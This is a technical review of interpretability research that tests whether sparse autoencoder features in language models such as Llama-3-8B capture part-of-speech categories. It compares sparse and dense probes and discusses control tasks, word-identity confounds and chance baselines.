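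The first word of each sentence probably accounts for a disproportionate share of these errors. In the templates built around verbs, we can estimate how many groups each added word activates:

| Template | Words | Precision | Recall | Groups activated per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *I* + verb | 2 | 0.162 | 0.975 | 12.0 |
| *I* + verb + adverb | 3 | 0.175 | 0.970 | 16.6 |
| *I* + verb + adverb + punctuation | 4 | 0.191 | 0.975 | 20.4 |

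The last column is the number of words multiplied by recall and divided by precision. A word added at the end cannot change the activations before it, so the adverb activates about 4.6 groups and the punctuation mark about 3.8. If the verb activates about as many groups as the adverb, *I* activates more than seven. This fits the first-token artefact that the researchers found in these templates. The other words would still each activate about three groups too many.

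The templates show that the groups respond to the right words. When the researchers added *loyal* to "There is a dog", more features in the adjective group fired. But some adjective features also fired on sentences with a noun and no adjective, and some adverb features fired on sentences with a verb and no adverb.

For ordinary text, they used GUM's test split and computed $M_{c,c'}$, the share of words with tag $c$ on which the group for tag $c'$ fires. They summarised the results for each tag in a distinctiveness score:

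$$D(c)=\frac{M_{c,c}}{\sum_{c'}M_{c,c'}}$$

The denominator is the average number of groups that fire on a word with tag $c$. Mean distinctiveness was 0.27. A tag's own group typically fires on about 95 per cent of its words, and 0.95 divided by 0.27 is about 3.5. An average word therefore activates its own group and about two and a half others. (Working from the score for each tag gives 2.9 others if all tags count equally and 2.3 if common tags count for more.)

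The average varies widely between parts of speech. A determiner or preposition activates about 1.8 other groups, a noun 1.9, and an adverb 3.5. An interjection activates about nine, more than half of the groups. Bondielli and colleagues attribute this partly to annotation, because UD can tag words as varied as *like*, *well* and *God* as interjections. Interjections also often open a sentence, so first-token features may contribute.

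The paper states that a distinctiveness of 1 would mean that a group fires only on words with its own tag. This is not what the formula measures. It takes the words with one tag and asks which groups fire on them, so it cannot register a group's firings on words with other tags. Suppose there are only nouns and verbs. The noun group fires on every word, and the verb group fires on every verb and nothing else:

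| | Noun group fires | Verb group fires | Distinctiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Verbs | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The noun group gets a perfect score even though it fires indiscriminately. Verbs score poorly, although their group makes no mistakes. A group's precision shows how specific it is to its tag, and can be calculated from the group's column in the matrix by weighting each entry by the number of words with that entry's tag. We can estimate the overall precision of all groups from the published scores. If the tags are as common in the test split as in the training split, a word activates its own group 0.96 times on average and other groups 2.3 times, which gives a precision of about 0.29. This is higher than in the controlled sentences but still low.

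Many of the overlaps make linguistic sense. Features for nouns and proper nouns fire on each other's words, which occupy similar positions in a sentence. The groups for verbs and nouns overlap on forms such as *drink*, and those for subordinating conjunctions and prepositions overlap on *after* and *since*. Adjective features often fire on nouns, perhaps because adjectives and nouns often appear next to each other. Overlaps on words like *drink* suggest that a feature responds to the word itself, whatever its function in the sentence. A feature for all nominal words, by contrast, may represent a real category that UD divides in two.

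### Languages with known categories

A model trained on natural text may not use the treebank's categories. Menon, Krueger and colleagues reduced this uncertainty by training small transformers on artificial languages with known rules (*Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, 2024). One was a fragment of English with ten words in each of six parts of speech: nouns, pronouns, verbs, adjectives, adverbs and conjunctions. Another consisted of matched brackets, and a third of arithmetic expressions. More than 99 per cent of the strings the models generated were valid.

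They then trained SAEs on the output of the first of each model's two blocks and inspected the features by hand. In the English model, they measured the correlation between a feature's activation and membership in a part of speech:

| Part of speech | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Adverbs | 0.999 |
| Adjectives | 0.985 |
| Verbs | 0.964 |
| Conjunctions | 0.932 |

According to the paper's main text, each part of speech has its own feature, but the detailed results list only these four. The grammar may explain why nouns and pronouns are missing. What can follow a noun or pronoun depends on whether it is a subject or an object, not on which of the two it is, so distinguishing them would do little to help the model predict what comes next. The researchers may also have overlooked some features, since they searched by hand.

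Even the four successes came under lenient conditions. The SAE had 1,024 features, and 128 of them could be active at once, which equals the number of coordinates in the activation. The categories were also easy to recover because every word belonged to only one part of speech. A feature could represent a category as a list of ten words, without using context as it would need to do to tell "the drink" from "to drink".

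The results depended heavily on how Menon and colleagues trained the SAEs. Those with a TopK rule consistently had more interpretable features than those with an L1 penalty. To measure how much of the model's information the SAEs preserved, they replaced the model's activations with the SAEs' reconstructions and counted how many of the generated sentences were still grammatical. For TopK SAEs trained on the English fragment, an average of 92 per cent were grammatical without normalisation, 81 per cent with normalised inputs, and 0.4 per cent with normalised inputs and reconstructions. No version with an L1 penalty averaged much more than 1 per cent. These averages cover several dictionary sizes and sparsity settings, so a well-tuned L1 version might have done better. The underlying model and its grammar were the same in every case, so if a researcher fails to find a noun feature in one SAE,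 the training settings may be the cause rather than the model.

A strong correlation also did not mean that the model used the feature. Menon and colleagues fixed the adjective feature at values from its negative to its positive maximum while the model generated text. The mix of parts of speech barely changed, although the grammar allows only a noun after an adjective. They then added a term to the SAE's training loss to encourage features that affect the output. The resulting SAEs had several features each for adjectives, verbs and adverbs, and raising the adjective features made nouns more likely. They propose that the new loss favours these three tags because the words allowed after them do not depend on the earlier context, so the model can predict those words without attention. The training loss therefore helped determine which parts of speech had features, even though the grammar stayed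 the same.

### Other dictionaries and broader categories

Training objectives also affect where part-of-speech information appears in SAEs for ordinary language models. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) used dictionaries of about 16,000 features, training the first 20 per cent to have similar activations on neighbouring tokens and leaving the other 80 per cent free to vary. They expected grammatical information to collect in the second group, because a part of speech, unlike a topic, does not usually persist from one word to the next.

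They tested this on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B with probes that used between 1 and 20 features. The labels came from spaCy, an automatic tagger, rather than from a treebank. The features in the second part could predict parts of speech on their own. In a Matryoshka SAE with the same division but no pressure towards similar activations, the first 20 per cent of the features accounted for nearly all of the probes' performance. Overall accuracy on parts of speech was about the same in both designs. Two SAEs can therefore encode the same information in quite different features, and a group that Bondielli and colleagues identify in one SAE may not have a counterpart in another.

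Bhalla and colleagues also found that enlarging the first part from 20 to 50 per cent of the Pythia dictionary lowered the accuracy of five-feature probes on parts of speech by 0.08. Comparing each token with a randomly chosen earlier token, instead of the one immediately before it, lowered accuracy by 0.10.

Some SAEs may have features for distinctions coarser than the UD tags. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* studied features in Gemma-2-2B that fire on more than 10 per cent of tokens. A perfect noun feature would be in this set, but a perfect determiner feature probably would not, because only about 8 per cent of the words in GUM are determiners.

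The study used about 200,000 tokens from the Brown Corpus, an older collection of American English, and merged related tags, such as those for singular and plural nouns. It then measured how well each category predicted whether a feature fires, using the area under the ROC curve (AUC), for which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because a word is either in the category or not, and the feature either fires or doesn't, this AUC is the average of the share of the feature's firings that fall inside the category and the share of its non-firings that fall outside it. Feature A from our earlier example would score 0.90 for nouns and feature B 0.70. A's low recall barely lowers its score, because most of the words on which it does not fire are not nouns.

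No single part of speech predicted these features well enough to satisfy the researchers, although nouns and proper nouns together did better than verbs. The researchers then combined nouns, proper nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs into one class of "meaningful words", which reached an AUC of about 0.8 for many of the features in early layers. That score still leaves many exceptions, and the researchers arrived at the class after narrower ones had failed, so a test on new text would be useful. However, linguists often divide content words from function words in much the same way, and an SAE could have a feature for that division without having one for nouns or verbs. Some features are narrower, such as one in layer 3 that fires selectively on proper nouns.

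### How far do the results generalise?

The Llama results show that a few hundred features of one SAE contain most of the information needed to assign UD tags in English, but they also give reason to doubt that each tag has a single feature in that dictionary. The model itself may still have a single direction for nouns, because an SAE can split one direction into several features. The dictionary is very large, and a smaller one might contain fewer, broader features. The checks at layers 2 and 15 add two more SAEs, but all three come from the same developer and the same model. Training several SAEs on one layer with different random seeds and dictionary sizes would show whether results such as the group of four features for conjunctions are stable.

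Testing individual features on new words would also help. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, that a feature counts as grammatical only if it still follows the grammatical contrast when the words change. Bondielli and colleagues partly test this by putting 160 nouns in the same positions in controlled sentences. But their test counts a success when any feature in a group fires, so different features could be responsible for different nouns. Reporting how many of the 160 nouns each feature fires on would distinguish features for particular words from features for nouns in general.

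Comparing other languages with English would test the explanation based on vocabulary. English has one form of the definite article, while German has six (*der*, *die*, *das*, *den*, *dem* and *des*), and its other determiners also change with case and gender. If group size mainly reflects the number of word forms, German determiners should need more than the 11 features that English determiners need. If the group stayed about the same size, each feature would have to cover several forms, which would be better evidence for a category of determiners.

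## Do sparse features predict labels better than dense probes?

A dense probe on the original activation assigns part-of-speech tags more accurately than a classifier on the 498 features that Bondielli and colleagues selected.

A dense probe's score estimates how well a linear classifier can predict a label from the activation. The gap between this score and that of the same kind of classifier trained on all the SAE's features estimates how much linearly readable information the SAE loses. A k-sparse probe, which uses only k features, then shows how concentrated the remaining information is. An SAE cannot add information, but it may make a label easier for a linear probe to predict, so only experiments can show which probe does better.

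### The part-of-speech scores

Bondielli and colleagues report these scores for Llama-3-8B:

| Input to the probe | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Layer-30 activation | 0.92 | 0.84 |

Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for the 17 tags, so rare tags count as much as common ones. The SAE probe mislabels 12 per cent of words and the dense probe 8 per cent, so the SAE probe makes 1.5 times as many errors.

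It is unclear whether the SAE probe in this table uses the 498 selected features or the whole dictionary. The paper reports that it uses about eight times fewer features than the probes on raw vectors, which suggests the selected features, since the activation has 4,096 coordinates, or 8.2 times as many. The whole dictionary would supply about 32 times more inputs than the activation. But the paper also reports slightly different scores for a classifier on the 498 features: 0.87 and 0.76 in cross-validation, and 0.89 and 0.81 in a "train/test" evaluation. The 0.88 and 0.78 may therefore belong to the whole dictionary. If so, the dense probe scored higher with far fewer inputs. If the SAE probe used the selected features, it came within four points of the dense probe's accuracy with about an eighth of the inputs.

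The cross-validated scores are the safer estimate for the selected features. The higher pair of scores also appears in a table of results for each tag, which covers 177,410 words, or 70 per cent of the treebank. That is far too many for a test split, so the higher scores may come from the classifier's own training words. Even the cross-validated scores may be slightly too high, because the researchers selected the 498 features using the whole training split, including the words that each round of cross-validation held out. In cross-validation, the selected features score 5 points lower than the dense probe in accuracy and 8 points lower in macro F1.

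A few rare tags could account for much of the gap in macro F1. In the per-tag table, precision is only 0.36 for interjections, 0.33 for symbols and 0.14 for the miscellaneous tag X. These three tags cover 1.4 per cent of the words, but without them macro F1 would rise from 0.81 to 0.89. Bondielli and colleagues do not report the dense probe's score for each tag, so we can't tell whether its advantage extends to nouns and verbs.

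### A comparison on 113 other tasks

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) make the most extensive comparison. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. None concerns a word's part of speech. For each text, they took the activation at the last token in layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B.

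Their SAE probes were logistic regressions on the 16 or 128 features whose mean activations differed most between classes. The SAEs had about 16,000, 131,000 or 1 million features. They compared these probes with five methods that used the original activations: logistic regression, logistic regression on principal components (the directions along which the activations vary most), nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. They tried ten settings of each baseline and kept the setting that did best on validation data.

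The main measure is AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. To avoid rewarding an SAE probe for luck on the test data, Kantamneni and colleagues imagined a researcher who always uses the method with the best validation score, and asked whether adding SAE probes to the available methods would improve that researcher's test results.

They expected SAE probes to help most when the training data were poor, since a few meaningful inputs should be easier to learn from than thousands of arbitrary coordinates. The results did not support this:

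| Condition | What varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ample, balanced data | Up to 1,024 training examples | SAE probe selected on 14 of 113 tasks; average test score fell slightly |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No meaningful average gain |
| Class imbalance | 5 to 95 per cent positive examples | No meaningful average gain |
| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels flipped | No meaningful average gain over logistic regression |
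| Distribution shift | 8 tasks with altered test texts | Logistic regression generally did better |

The last two conditions compare logistic regression directly with one SAE probe, because the validation data no longer resemble the test data. Some design details favoured the SAEs. For example, when several methods had perfect validation scores, which was common with very few examples, the procedure picked an SAE probe. Offering several SAE probes may have put them at a disadvantage, since one could score well on the validation data by chance. But a direct comparison between the best SAE probe and the best baseline also favoured the baseline. Average results were similar for Llama-3.1-8B with another developer's SAE, although SAE probes clearly helped on a few tasks.

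SAE probes can fail on altered texts when a feature matches the label on the original data without representing the concept more generally. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 on French translations of those sentences because it did not fire on the French phrase at all. A supposed noun feature could fail in the same way on nouns absent from the treebank.

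On most tasks, the score rose fairly smoothly as the number of features increased from 1 to 512, which suggests that no single feature represented the whole label.

### When sparse probes appear to win

Other researchers have reported better results for SAEs, but the size of the advantage can depend on the baseline. Bricken and colleagues found a small advantage for SAE probes that used each feature's maximum activation over all the tokens in a text. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 of their tasks, the SAE probe's win rate rose from 2.2 to 19.6 per cent. They then let the dense probe use the whole text too, by learning how much weight to put on each token. When both probes could use either the last token or the whole text, the SAE probe's win rate fell to 8.7 per cent.

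In their survey, Lamsiyah and colleagues use this result to help explain why studies disagree. Gallifant and colleagues, for instance, reported that SAE classifiers beat dense ones, but their dense baselines read only the last token. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that the baseline may not explain the whole disagreement, because the studies also differ in models, data and classifiers.

Sparse codes did much better than dense vectors in an older comparison on treebanks. Berend (2016), in *Sparse Coding of Neural Word Embeddings for Multilingual Sequence Labeling*, took word vectors that stay the same in every context and rewrote each one as a sparse combination of 1,024 learned directions. Across 12 treebanks, taggers that used the sparse codes were on average 3.3 to 10.4 percentage points more accurate than taggers that used the original vectors, depending on the type of vector. In English,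 for the best type, accuracy was 97.2 per cent with the sparse codes and 94.8 per cent with the original vectors.

The original vectors had only 64 coordinates, so the sparse tagger had 16 times as many possible inputs for each word. A linear classifier has limited ability to separate 12 word classes in 64 dimensions, and a larger non-linear code can help whether or not its entries are individually meaningful. A Llama activation has 4,096 coordinates, which may be why an SAE helps less there. Berend also used the tagging software's default regularisation for both kinds of input. The sparse inputs recorded only which directions were active and their signs, while the dense inputs were real numbers, so the same penalty may have suited one better than the other.

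SAEBench scores alone do not settle the question. The benchmark now includes a version of the 113 tasks, and *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reports results for an SAE with about 65,000 features trained on Gemma-2-2B. Probes on that SAE reached an average accuracy of 0.763 with one feature and 0.800 with five. Karvonen and colleagues caution that most SAEBench metrics are meant for comparing different SAEs on the same model. Testing whether 0.800 is better than the original activation offers would require running the same five-input probe on the activation's own coordinates.

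### What makes the comparison fair

The SAE probe and the dense probe should have the same number of inputs. Comparing 498 features with 4,096 coordinates puts the SAE at a disadvantage, while using all 130,246 active features gives the SAE probe many more weights to adjust than the dense probe. The natural comparison for the 498 selected features is a probe on 498 inputs from the original model, chosen by an equivalent procedure.

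Individual coordinates of the residual stream are an easy baseline to beat because the residual stream has no privileged basis. Neurons in the multi-layer perceptrons are a stronger baseline, since single neurons sometimes track grammatical properties. Principal components are perhaps the closest equivalent to SAE features, because both are found without labels. The researcher should select the $k$ components most closely related to the label, as with features. Taking the $k$ components with the largest variance would be a weaker test, since high-variance directions may have nothing to do with grammar.

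A dense probe and an SAE probe with the same number of inputs still differ in how their directions were found. A trained dense probe multiplies the activation by a single weight vector, which reduces everything it has learned about nouns to one number. It used noun labels to find that direction, whereas the SAE had to find its directions without them. So although someone could call the dense probe's output a feature and a perfect case of $k=1$, the probe is better treated as an estimate of what is linearly available than as a rival dictionary.

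The researcher should also tune the regularisation separately for each probe. The right strength depends on the scale and number of the inputs, so a setting that works for sparse features may not suit dense coordinates. Bondielli and colleagues varied the penalty for the classifier on their selected features and found almost no effect, but they report no such check for the dense probe. If the dense probe's present setting is poor, better tuning could widen its lead.

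Both probes should learn from the same words and use the same subword of each. The test words must not influence the choice of features. The difference between the probes' scores should also be larger than the variation between runs. Chanin evaluated one SAE five times with different random seeds and estimated how far apart the scores of two single runs must be to indicate a real difference. For probes with one feature, this threshold was 0.004 on the 113 tasks but 0.035 on SAEBench's original five datasets. Retraining the SAE adds more variation, and on the five datasets, the best of four similar SAE designs was different for each of three training seeds.

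### Why accuracy does not settle localisation

A claim that features localise a label is a claim about where the information is, and total accuracy does not test it directly. Suppose we train probes for nouns on two invented dictionaries. One has a feature that fires on nearly all nouns, while the other has a separate feature for each noun in the vocabulary:

| F1 for nouns | One noun feature | One feature per noun |
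|---|---|---|
| Dense probe | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Probe on all features | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Probe on the best feature | 0.91 | 0.07 |

The dense probe beats the dictionary that has a noun feature, perhaps because the SAE discarded weak cues that help with difficult words. The probe only ties with the dictionary that has no noun feature. Only the last row measures localisation.

A tie is even possible with no learning. Imagine a dictionary with two features for every coordinate $a_i$ of the activation, one for its positive values and one for its negative values. Any dense linear probe with weights $w$ then has an exact equivalent on these features:

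$$w\cdot a = \sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a_i) - \sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-a_i)$$

For Llama-3-8B, this dictionary would have 8,192 features. About half would be active on any given token, so it would not count as sparse, but a probe on all the features could match the dense probe on every tag.

Ties near the top of the scale are especially uninformative. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations built from known directions. Probes with 16 features detected individual directions with accuracy above 0.99 for almost every SAE, but the average similarity between an SAE's directions and the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. A probe can therefore be nearly perfect even when the dictionary only approximates the true directions.

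A dense probe's lead could also come from learning the annotators' mistakes, which SAE features are not trained on. Kantamneni and colleagues examined this in a dataset of sentences labelled grammatical or ungrammatical. A vote among three language models disagreed with 25 per cent of the labels. On the disputed sentences, a single SAE feature matched the vote better than logistic regression on the activation did. This is weaker evidence for the feature than it seems, because with only two possible answers, any classifier that follows the original labels less closely will match the vote better where it differs from them. Over all the sentences, the feature and the logistic regression were about equally accurate, so the feature did worse where the vote and the labels agreed.

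### Decomposition as a defence

Bondielli and colleagues argue that SAEs are valuable because they decompose the information about a tag into features that a researcher can examine one by one, which a dense probe cannot do as easily. They explicitly do not claim that SAEs make better probes. Kantamneni and colleagues accept part of this argument. A dense probe finds one coarse direction for a label, while an SAE probe can show several features of different importance, many of which already have descriptions on a public website.

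Lamsiyah and colleagues similarly recommend starting with a well-tuned supervised probe when the label is known in advance. They find SAEs more compelling when one set of features can be reused for many questions. Part-of-speech tags are known in advance, so on this view anyone who only wants to predict them should use a dense probe.

The defence is reasonable, but a decomposition can be wrong, so it needs a test that it could fail. An interpretable feature may only show that the probe has learned the wrong thing. In a task on telling human text from ChatGPT text, Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature with an AUC of 0.82 that fired mainly on punctuation. The AI texts in the dataset ended in a full stop more often than the human texts. Inspecting the feature led them to this flaw, but they could have found it without an SAE. When they ran the dense probe over 2.8 million tokens of other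 text, it also responded most strongly to punctuation.

Bondielli and colleagues did run a test of this kind on their selected features. Replacing half of the 498 features with random ones from the dictionary lowered cross-validated accuracy from 0.87 to 0.69, and replacing all of them lowered it to 0.24. The selected features are clearly related to the tags, but this test is easy to pass because random SAE features rarely fire.

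A harder test would also select the best features from the random alternative. According to Chanin, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a similar test, in which baselines with random features matched trained SAEs on sparse probing. If the same were true for parts of speech, the 498 features would owe their success more to the search through a large dictionary than to what the SAE learned. Repeating the selection on a random dictionary of the same size and sparsity, and on principal components, would show how much the trained features add.

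## How much of the agreement comes from word identity or chance?

Most English word forms nearly always have the same tag. *The* is a determiner, *of* is an adposition, and *table* is almost always a noun. A dictionary with a separate feature for each common word could therefore reproduce most of the tagset, even if none of its features responded to how a word is used.

The usual way to measure how much agreement comes from word identity is the most-frequent-tag baseline, which ignores context and gives each word the tag it has most often in the training text. The baseline is always right on words that have only one tag. If *work* occurs 60 times as a noun and 40 times as a verb in the training text, the baseline tags every *work* as a noun and is right 60 per cent of the time.

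Bondielli and colleagues do not report this baseline for GUM, but one of their probes comes close to it. They trained it on layer 0, the token embeddings that enter the model, where a token has the same vector in every sentence. It reached an accuracy of 0.88 and a macro F1 of 0.78, the same scores as their SAE probe at layer 30. Unlike a lookup table of whole words, this probe uses only the leftmost piece of a split word, so it gives the same tag to words that begin with the same piece. It can also often predict the tag of a word that never occurred in its training data, because similar words have similar embeddings.

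The dense probe on layer 30 has an accuracy of 0.92 and makes a third fewer errors than the layer-0 probe, which suggests that the model uses context to separate tags. The SAE probe, a classifier on the selected features, shows no such gain, and its accuracy hardly depends on depth. It scores 0.87 at layer 2, 0.88 at layer 15 and 0.87 at layer 30, although the model has had little opportunity to use context by layer 2. However, probes with the same accuracy can make different errors. The SAE features might resolve some ambiguous words correctly while failing to identify some rare ones.

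### Control tasks

To measure how much a probe can learn just by recognising words, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced the kind of control task that Voita and Titov later used. They drew a random tag for each word type, meaning each distinct word form, and gave that tag to every occurrence of the word. If $C(v)$ is the tag drawn for type $v$, the labels for a sentence are

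$$f_{\text{control}}(x_1,\dots,x_T) = \big(C(x_1),\dots,C(x_T)\big)$$

Each word type gets one random tag, drawn in proportion to the tags' real frequencies. *Dog* might always be a preposition, for example, and *of* always a plural noun. Grammar does not help to predict these labels, so a probe has to identify each word and memorise its tag. Its accuracy can be at most the share of test words whose types occurred in training, plus some lucky guesses on the rest.

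They defined selectivity as the accuracy on the real tags minus the accuracy on the random ones. These are their results for the 45 tags of the Penn Treebank, using the first layer of ELMo:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, weight matrix of rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
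| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All four probes are about equally accurate on the real tags, but the one with 1,000 hidden units can also memorise nearly all the random ones. Its high accuracy is therefore weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Dropout, then the most popular way to restrain probes, randomly switches off inputs during training. It did not reliably help, but training on fewer sentences did, because the probes needed fewer examples to learn the real tags than the random ones.

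The score on random tags also depends on the representation. In ELMo's second layer, accuracy on the real tags was slightly lower (96.6), but selectivity rose to 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested this directly by repeating a control task with the same three probing methods on a model with random weights. Accuracy on the random tags fell substantially for all three.

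Word identity also matters when comparing layers. In *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, Aduah and Meyer (2025) used a control task to probe seven models on six languages. Selectivity was low in the early layers, rose through the middle ones and peaked in the deeper ones. It was positive in every layer for all the languages except Igbo, which is poorly represented in the models' training data. Aduah and Meyer interpret the rise in selectivity as syntactic information concentrating in the deeper layers. But part of the rise could come from those layers losing information about word identity, which would lower the score on random tags even if grammatical information stayed the same.

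### Random labels in Llama-3-8B

When Bondielli and colleagues gave each word type a random UD tag, their probe reached an accuracy of 0.54 and a macro F1 of 0.42. For the real tags, their text gives an accuracy of 0.88 and a macro F1 of 0.97, but the 0.97 is probably a mistake. Their results table has 0.78, which is 36 points above the random-tag F1 and so fits the gap of 34 to 37 points they report. An F1 of 0.97 would make the difference 55 points.

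They conclude from this gap that word identity plays a minor role because, they argue, a probe relying only on word identity would fit the random labels as well as the real ones. That is true of a lookup table with an entry for every word, but not necessarily of a linear probe on features that group similar words.

Suppose a feature fires on *dog*, *cat*, *horse* and *cow* in every context, and the words are equally common. A probe can use this feature to tag all four correctly as nouns with a single weight. If the words are instead randomly assigned the tags noun, verb, determiner and adposition, one each, a probe using only this feature can get at most one of the four right. The accuracy gap is at least 75 points, even though the feature never uses context.

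The layer-0 probe supports this objection, because it has no access to context and still does as well as the SAE probe on the real tags. Bondielli and colleagues do not report a random-label score for layer 0, which would be the most useful comparison. If random labels also lowered accuracy at layer 0 to about 0.54, the gap at layer 30 would not be evidence that the features respond to anything beyond the word itself.

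An accuracy of 0.54 on arbitrary labels is also quite high for 17 tags. A few very common words and punctuation marks make up much of any English text, and the probe may be memorising their labels. For these words, identity alone is enough to explain the score on the real tags.

The control shows that the probe does more than memorise arbitrary pairs of words and tags. The features group words in a way that fits the parts of speech, which is a kind of lexical knowledge and may be interesting in itself. But the claim that word identity plays a "minor role" seems too strong, especially since the researchers attribute the small groups for closed classes to the number of word forms.

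### Testing features on ambiguous and unseen words

A stricter test scores features only on words that can carry more than one tag. In the following example, two invented features fire on some of the 100 occurrences of *work*:

| | Word detector | Context-sensitive feature |
|---|---|---|
| Firings on the 60 noun uses | 60 | 54 |
| Firings on the 40 verb uses | 40 | 4 |
| Precision for nouns | 0.60 | 0.93 |
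| Recall for nouns | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| F1 for nouns | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Information about the tag (bits) | 0 | 0.51 |

The word detector still has a respectable F1 because most uses of *work* are nouns. Its mutual information with the tag is zero, however, because it fires on every occurrence and so can't distinguish nouns from other uses. The context-sensitive feature removes 53 per cent of the 0.97 bits of uncertainty about the tag.

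Conditional mutual information extends this calculation to the whole vocabulary. If $W$ is the word form, $X$ is whether the feature fires and $Y$ is the label, then

$$I(X;Y \mid W) = \sum_w p(w)\, I(X;Y \mid W=w)$$

A feature that only detects particular words scores zero, however many words it covers. The maximum score is $H(Y \mid W)$, the uncertainty that remains once we know the word form, which can be very small. Suppose these 100 occurrences of *work* are the only ambiguous words in our text of 10,000 words, and the noun label has an entropy of 0.658 bits. Then $H(Y \mid W)$ is 0.0097 bits, so 98.5 per cent of the information in a perfect noun feature is already available from the word forms. It therefore makes sense to divide the conditional score by $H(Y \mid W)$, which gives the context-sensitive feature 0.53 in this text.

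The estimate needs care because it is calculated separately for each form and then totaled. With two tags and a feature that either fires or doesn't, each ambiguous form adds about 0.00007 bits of upward bias to the total under the usual approximation, regardless of how common the form is. In a text of the same length with 500 ambiguous forms, the bias would be about 0.036 bits, seven times the information our feature provides about *work*. The approximation is rough for rare forms, so it would be safer to leave them out or estimate the bias by shuffling the labels.

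Even a high conditional score does not show that a feature represents nouns. A feature that fires on any word directly after *the* would score well on *work*, because "the work" is nearly always a noun phrase. A researcher can test whether a feature is responding to the previous word by also conditioning on that word, or by checking phrases such as "the hard work", where another word separates *the* from *work*.

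We also can't expect a perfect score from a model that processes text from left to right. The activation at *Work* is the same in "Work is scarce" and "Work with me", so no feature there could distinguish the noun from the verb.

Another test is to hold out word types. The researcher selects features using some nouns and verbs, then scores them on others that do not appear in the selection data. A feature that detects only the word *work* gets no credit on a held-out word such as *giraffe*. Inflected forms of a word should go in the same part of the split, since a feature for *giraffe* may also fire on *giraffes*. The test split used by Bondielli and colleagues contains new sentences, but many of the words in it will also have occurred in training.

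Holding out words tests whether a feature generalises to new words, but not whether it uses context. A feature for words that end in *-ness* would generalise to new nouns while ignoring the rest of the sentence. The embedding of *giraffe* probably resembles those of other animals, so a layer-0 probe could tag it correctly without having been trained on it. The test is also hard to apply to closed classes, which have so few words to hold out. For determiners, removing *the* and *a* would leave a small and unusual set.

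### How good a match can chance produce?

The best-matching feature may match a label by luck, especially if the label is rare. Suppose a label applies to 10 of our 10,000 words, and each of 131,072 features fires on 10 words at random. The average F1 would be 0.001, but we would expect about five features to fire on two of the labelled words, for an F1 of 0.2. For nouns, if every feature fired on 1,700 random words, the average F1 would be 0.17 and the best only about 0.21.

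A permutation test can measure this effect. The researcher shuffles the labels, repeats the whole search, records the best score, and does this a few hundred times. The real best score should exceed nearly all the shuffled ones. Repeating the search each time is important because shuffling the labels for only the winning feature would ignore the other 131,071 candidates.

The choice of shuffle determines what the test rules out. Shuffling the labels over the whole text breaks every connection between words and tags, so even a detector for *of* would pass as a match for adpositions. Giving each word type one random label, as in a control task, means all occurrences of a word share a label. This models chance more realistically, because real features often fire on repeated words. The strictest version shuffles labels only within each word form, so *work* keeps its 60 noun labels and 40 verb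 labels, but they move between occurrences. The word detector's F1 stays at 0.75, so none of its score depends on context. The context-sensitive feature's F1 falls from 0.92 to an average of 0.59.

The random replacement test by Bondielli and colleagues gives a lower baseline. Replacing all 498 selected features with random ones gave an accuracy of 0.24, while a classifier that called every word a noun would score 0.17. Keeping a quarter of the selected features raised accuracy to 0.49, which suggests that the result does not depend on just a handful of them.

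SAE features rarely fire, so most words activate no feature in the random set. If 100 of the 131,072 features are active on a typical word, a random set of 498 will average only 0.38 active features per word. At least 62 per cent of words then activate none of them, and the classifier has to give all those words the same tag. The selected features, by contrast, fire on nearly every word.

A harder baseline would use random features that fire about as often as the selected ones. For example, the researcher would pair a selected feature that fires on 8 per cent of words with a random one that fires on about as many. The classifier would then have some information about most words, and its accuracy would probably be well above 0.24. Any remaining advantage of the selected features would have to come from which words they fire on. Matching would be difficult in practice because few features fire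 so often, and the selection may already include many of them.

### Random dictionaries and random models

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* compares trained SAEs with versions in which some weights stay at their random starting values. The main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and dictionaries of 73,728 features. The probing tasks included sentiment and the language of a text, but not parts of speech. With one feature per probe and 225 features active per token, a fully trained SAE reached an average accuracy of 0.70, where guessing would score 0.50. A version with a frozen random decoder also reached 0.70, and one with a frozen random encoder reached 0.65. The researchers attribute the frozen versions' accuracy to chance, because among tens of thousands of features, some will correlate with any given concept.

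For scoring against a treebank, the frozen encoder is a more relevant baseline than the frozen decoder, because the encoder determines where a feature fires and an SAE with a frozen decoder can still learn that. A frozen encoder differs from shuffled labels because its features still respond to real activations. If the activations contain a direction for nouns, some random directions will point partly the same way, and the search will find them. If a trained SAE only matches this baseline, the comparison doesn't show that its training helped to isolate nouns, but the model may still represent them.

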